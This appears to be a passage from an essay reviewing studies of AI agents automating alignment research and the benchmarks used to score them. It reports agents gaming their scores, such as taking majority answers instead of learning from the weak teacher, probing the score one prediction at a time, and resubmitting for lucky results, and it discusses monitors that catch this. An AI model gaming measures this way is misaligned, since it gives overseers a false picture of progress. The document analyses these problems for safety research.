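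The most realistic part of the study has a similar problem. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and in 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. But the study measured success with Petri, the same test whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise. The result shows that AI can quickly improve a frontier model's Petri score, but it is much weaker evidence that the version trained on Sonnet 5's data is almost as safe as the released one.

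Agents sometimes deliberately exploit the measure used to score them. In the weak-to-strong experiment, one agent found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the strong model choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher. Others worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests hard to cheat on, but had not predicted any of these exploits. In the later study, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by luck.

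*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, 2026) argues that automating alignment research would be dangerous even if agents never tried to sabotage it. Many alignment tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. If researchers select the agents whose work looks best to reviewers, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes. For example, if three checks each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw and are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 10%, and a safety report that treated them as independent would greatly underestimate the risk of missing a flaw.

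A later version of Chen and colleagues' paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). This title is more accurate because some failures are rare or appear only in the newest models, so they have no benchmark and agents have no score to improve. Forecasters should therefore predict benchmark scores and safety outcomes separately, and say what evidence would settle each prediction.

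### Should researchers codify more on purpose?

Hobbhahn argues that safety researchers should prepare now for more capable agents by writing well-defined project proposals and developing measures that are hard to game. When carrying out a project takes little effort, researchers spend most of their time deciding what to do and judging the result. Carlsmith adds that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to learn from. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* suggests writing a rubric for a less clearly defined problem, letting agents optimize for it, and revising the rubric until it is so hard to exploit that the agents produce something interesting.

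The experiments give more support for writing measures than for writing proposals. Agents did well when they had a good score to work toward, and they got no clear benefit from researchers' ideas. A proposal could still help by directing agents to a problem they would not have chosen. Neither study tested this, because both gave the agents their problem from the start.

Good measures are hard to produce, however. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents and people creating benchmarks together and found that people were still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) therefore groups designing measures with conceptual research, although today the same people often design the benchmark and run the experiments. If that grouping is right, a plan to codify safety research would soon depend on codifying conceptual research,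 which is the hardest part to codify.

One objection is that the plan would draw people and money toward whatever is easy to measure. A laboratory with ten rising scores might feel safer than one with a single unanswered question about deception, even if the question matters more. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post warned that automating the experiments without the theory could lead AI systems to start improving themselves before anyone has a framework that would hold for much more capable systems. Wen and colleagues hope instead that handing routine experiments to agents could free researchers to work on vaguer problems. The outcome depends on how laboratories use the time they save, which the experiments don't show.

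Codifying safety research could also speed up capabilities research. An agent that can raise a safety score by trying hundreds of training methods has most of the skills it needs to raise a coding score. Anthropic has published the code for its automated researchers, and someone could presumably replace the safety benchmarks with capabilities benchmarks. Cotton-Barratt thinks the overlap is so large that speeding up automated experiments should not be a priority. He expects companies to develop them anyway as they automate capabilities research, so he thinks it is more useful to specify better things for the experiments to measure.

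Hobbhahn guesses that most AI companies already have pipelines for improving capabilities. If so, a public pipeline for safety would add little to what they can do. This argument is weaker for smaller developers, who may not have such pipelines. A benchmark for deception is less likely to advance capabilities than a general research system, because it is of little use for making a model better at coding.

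Researchers could also test a measure before letting agents optimize it. They could plant a flaw in some models and check whether the measure distinguishes them from unmodified models, as Gupta and colleagues did with Bloom. They could then have agents raise the score and check whether the flaw is gone or just harder to detect. This would catch many bad measures with little effort, but only for the kinds of flaw researchers thought to plant.
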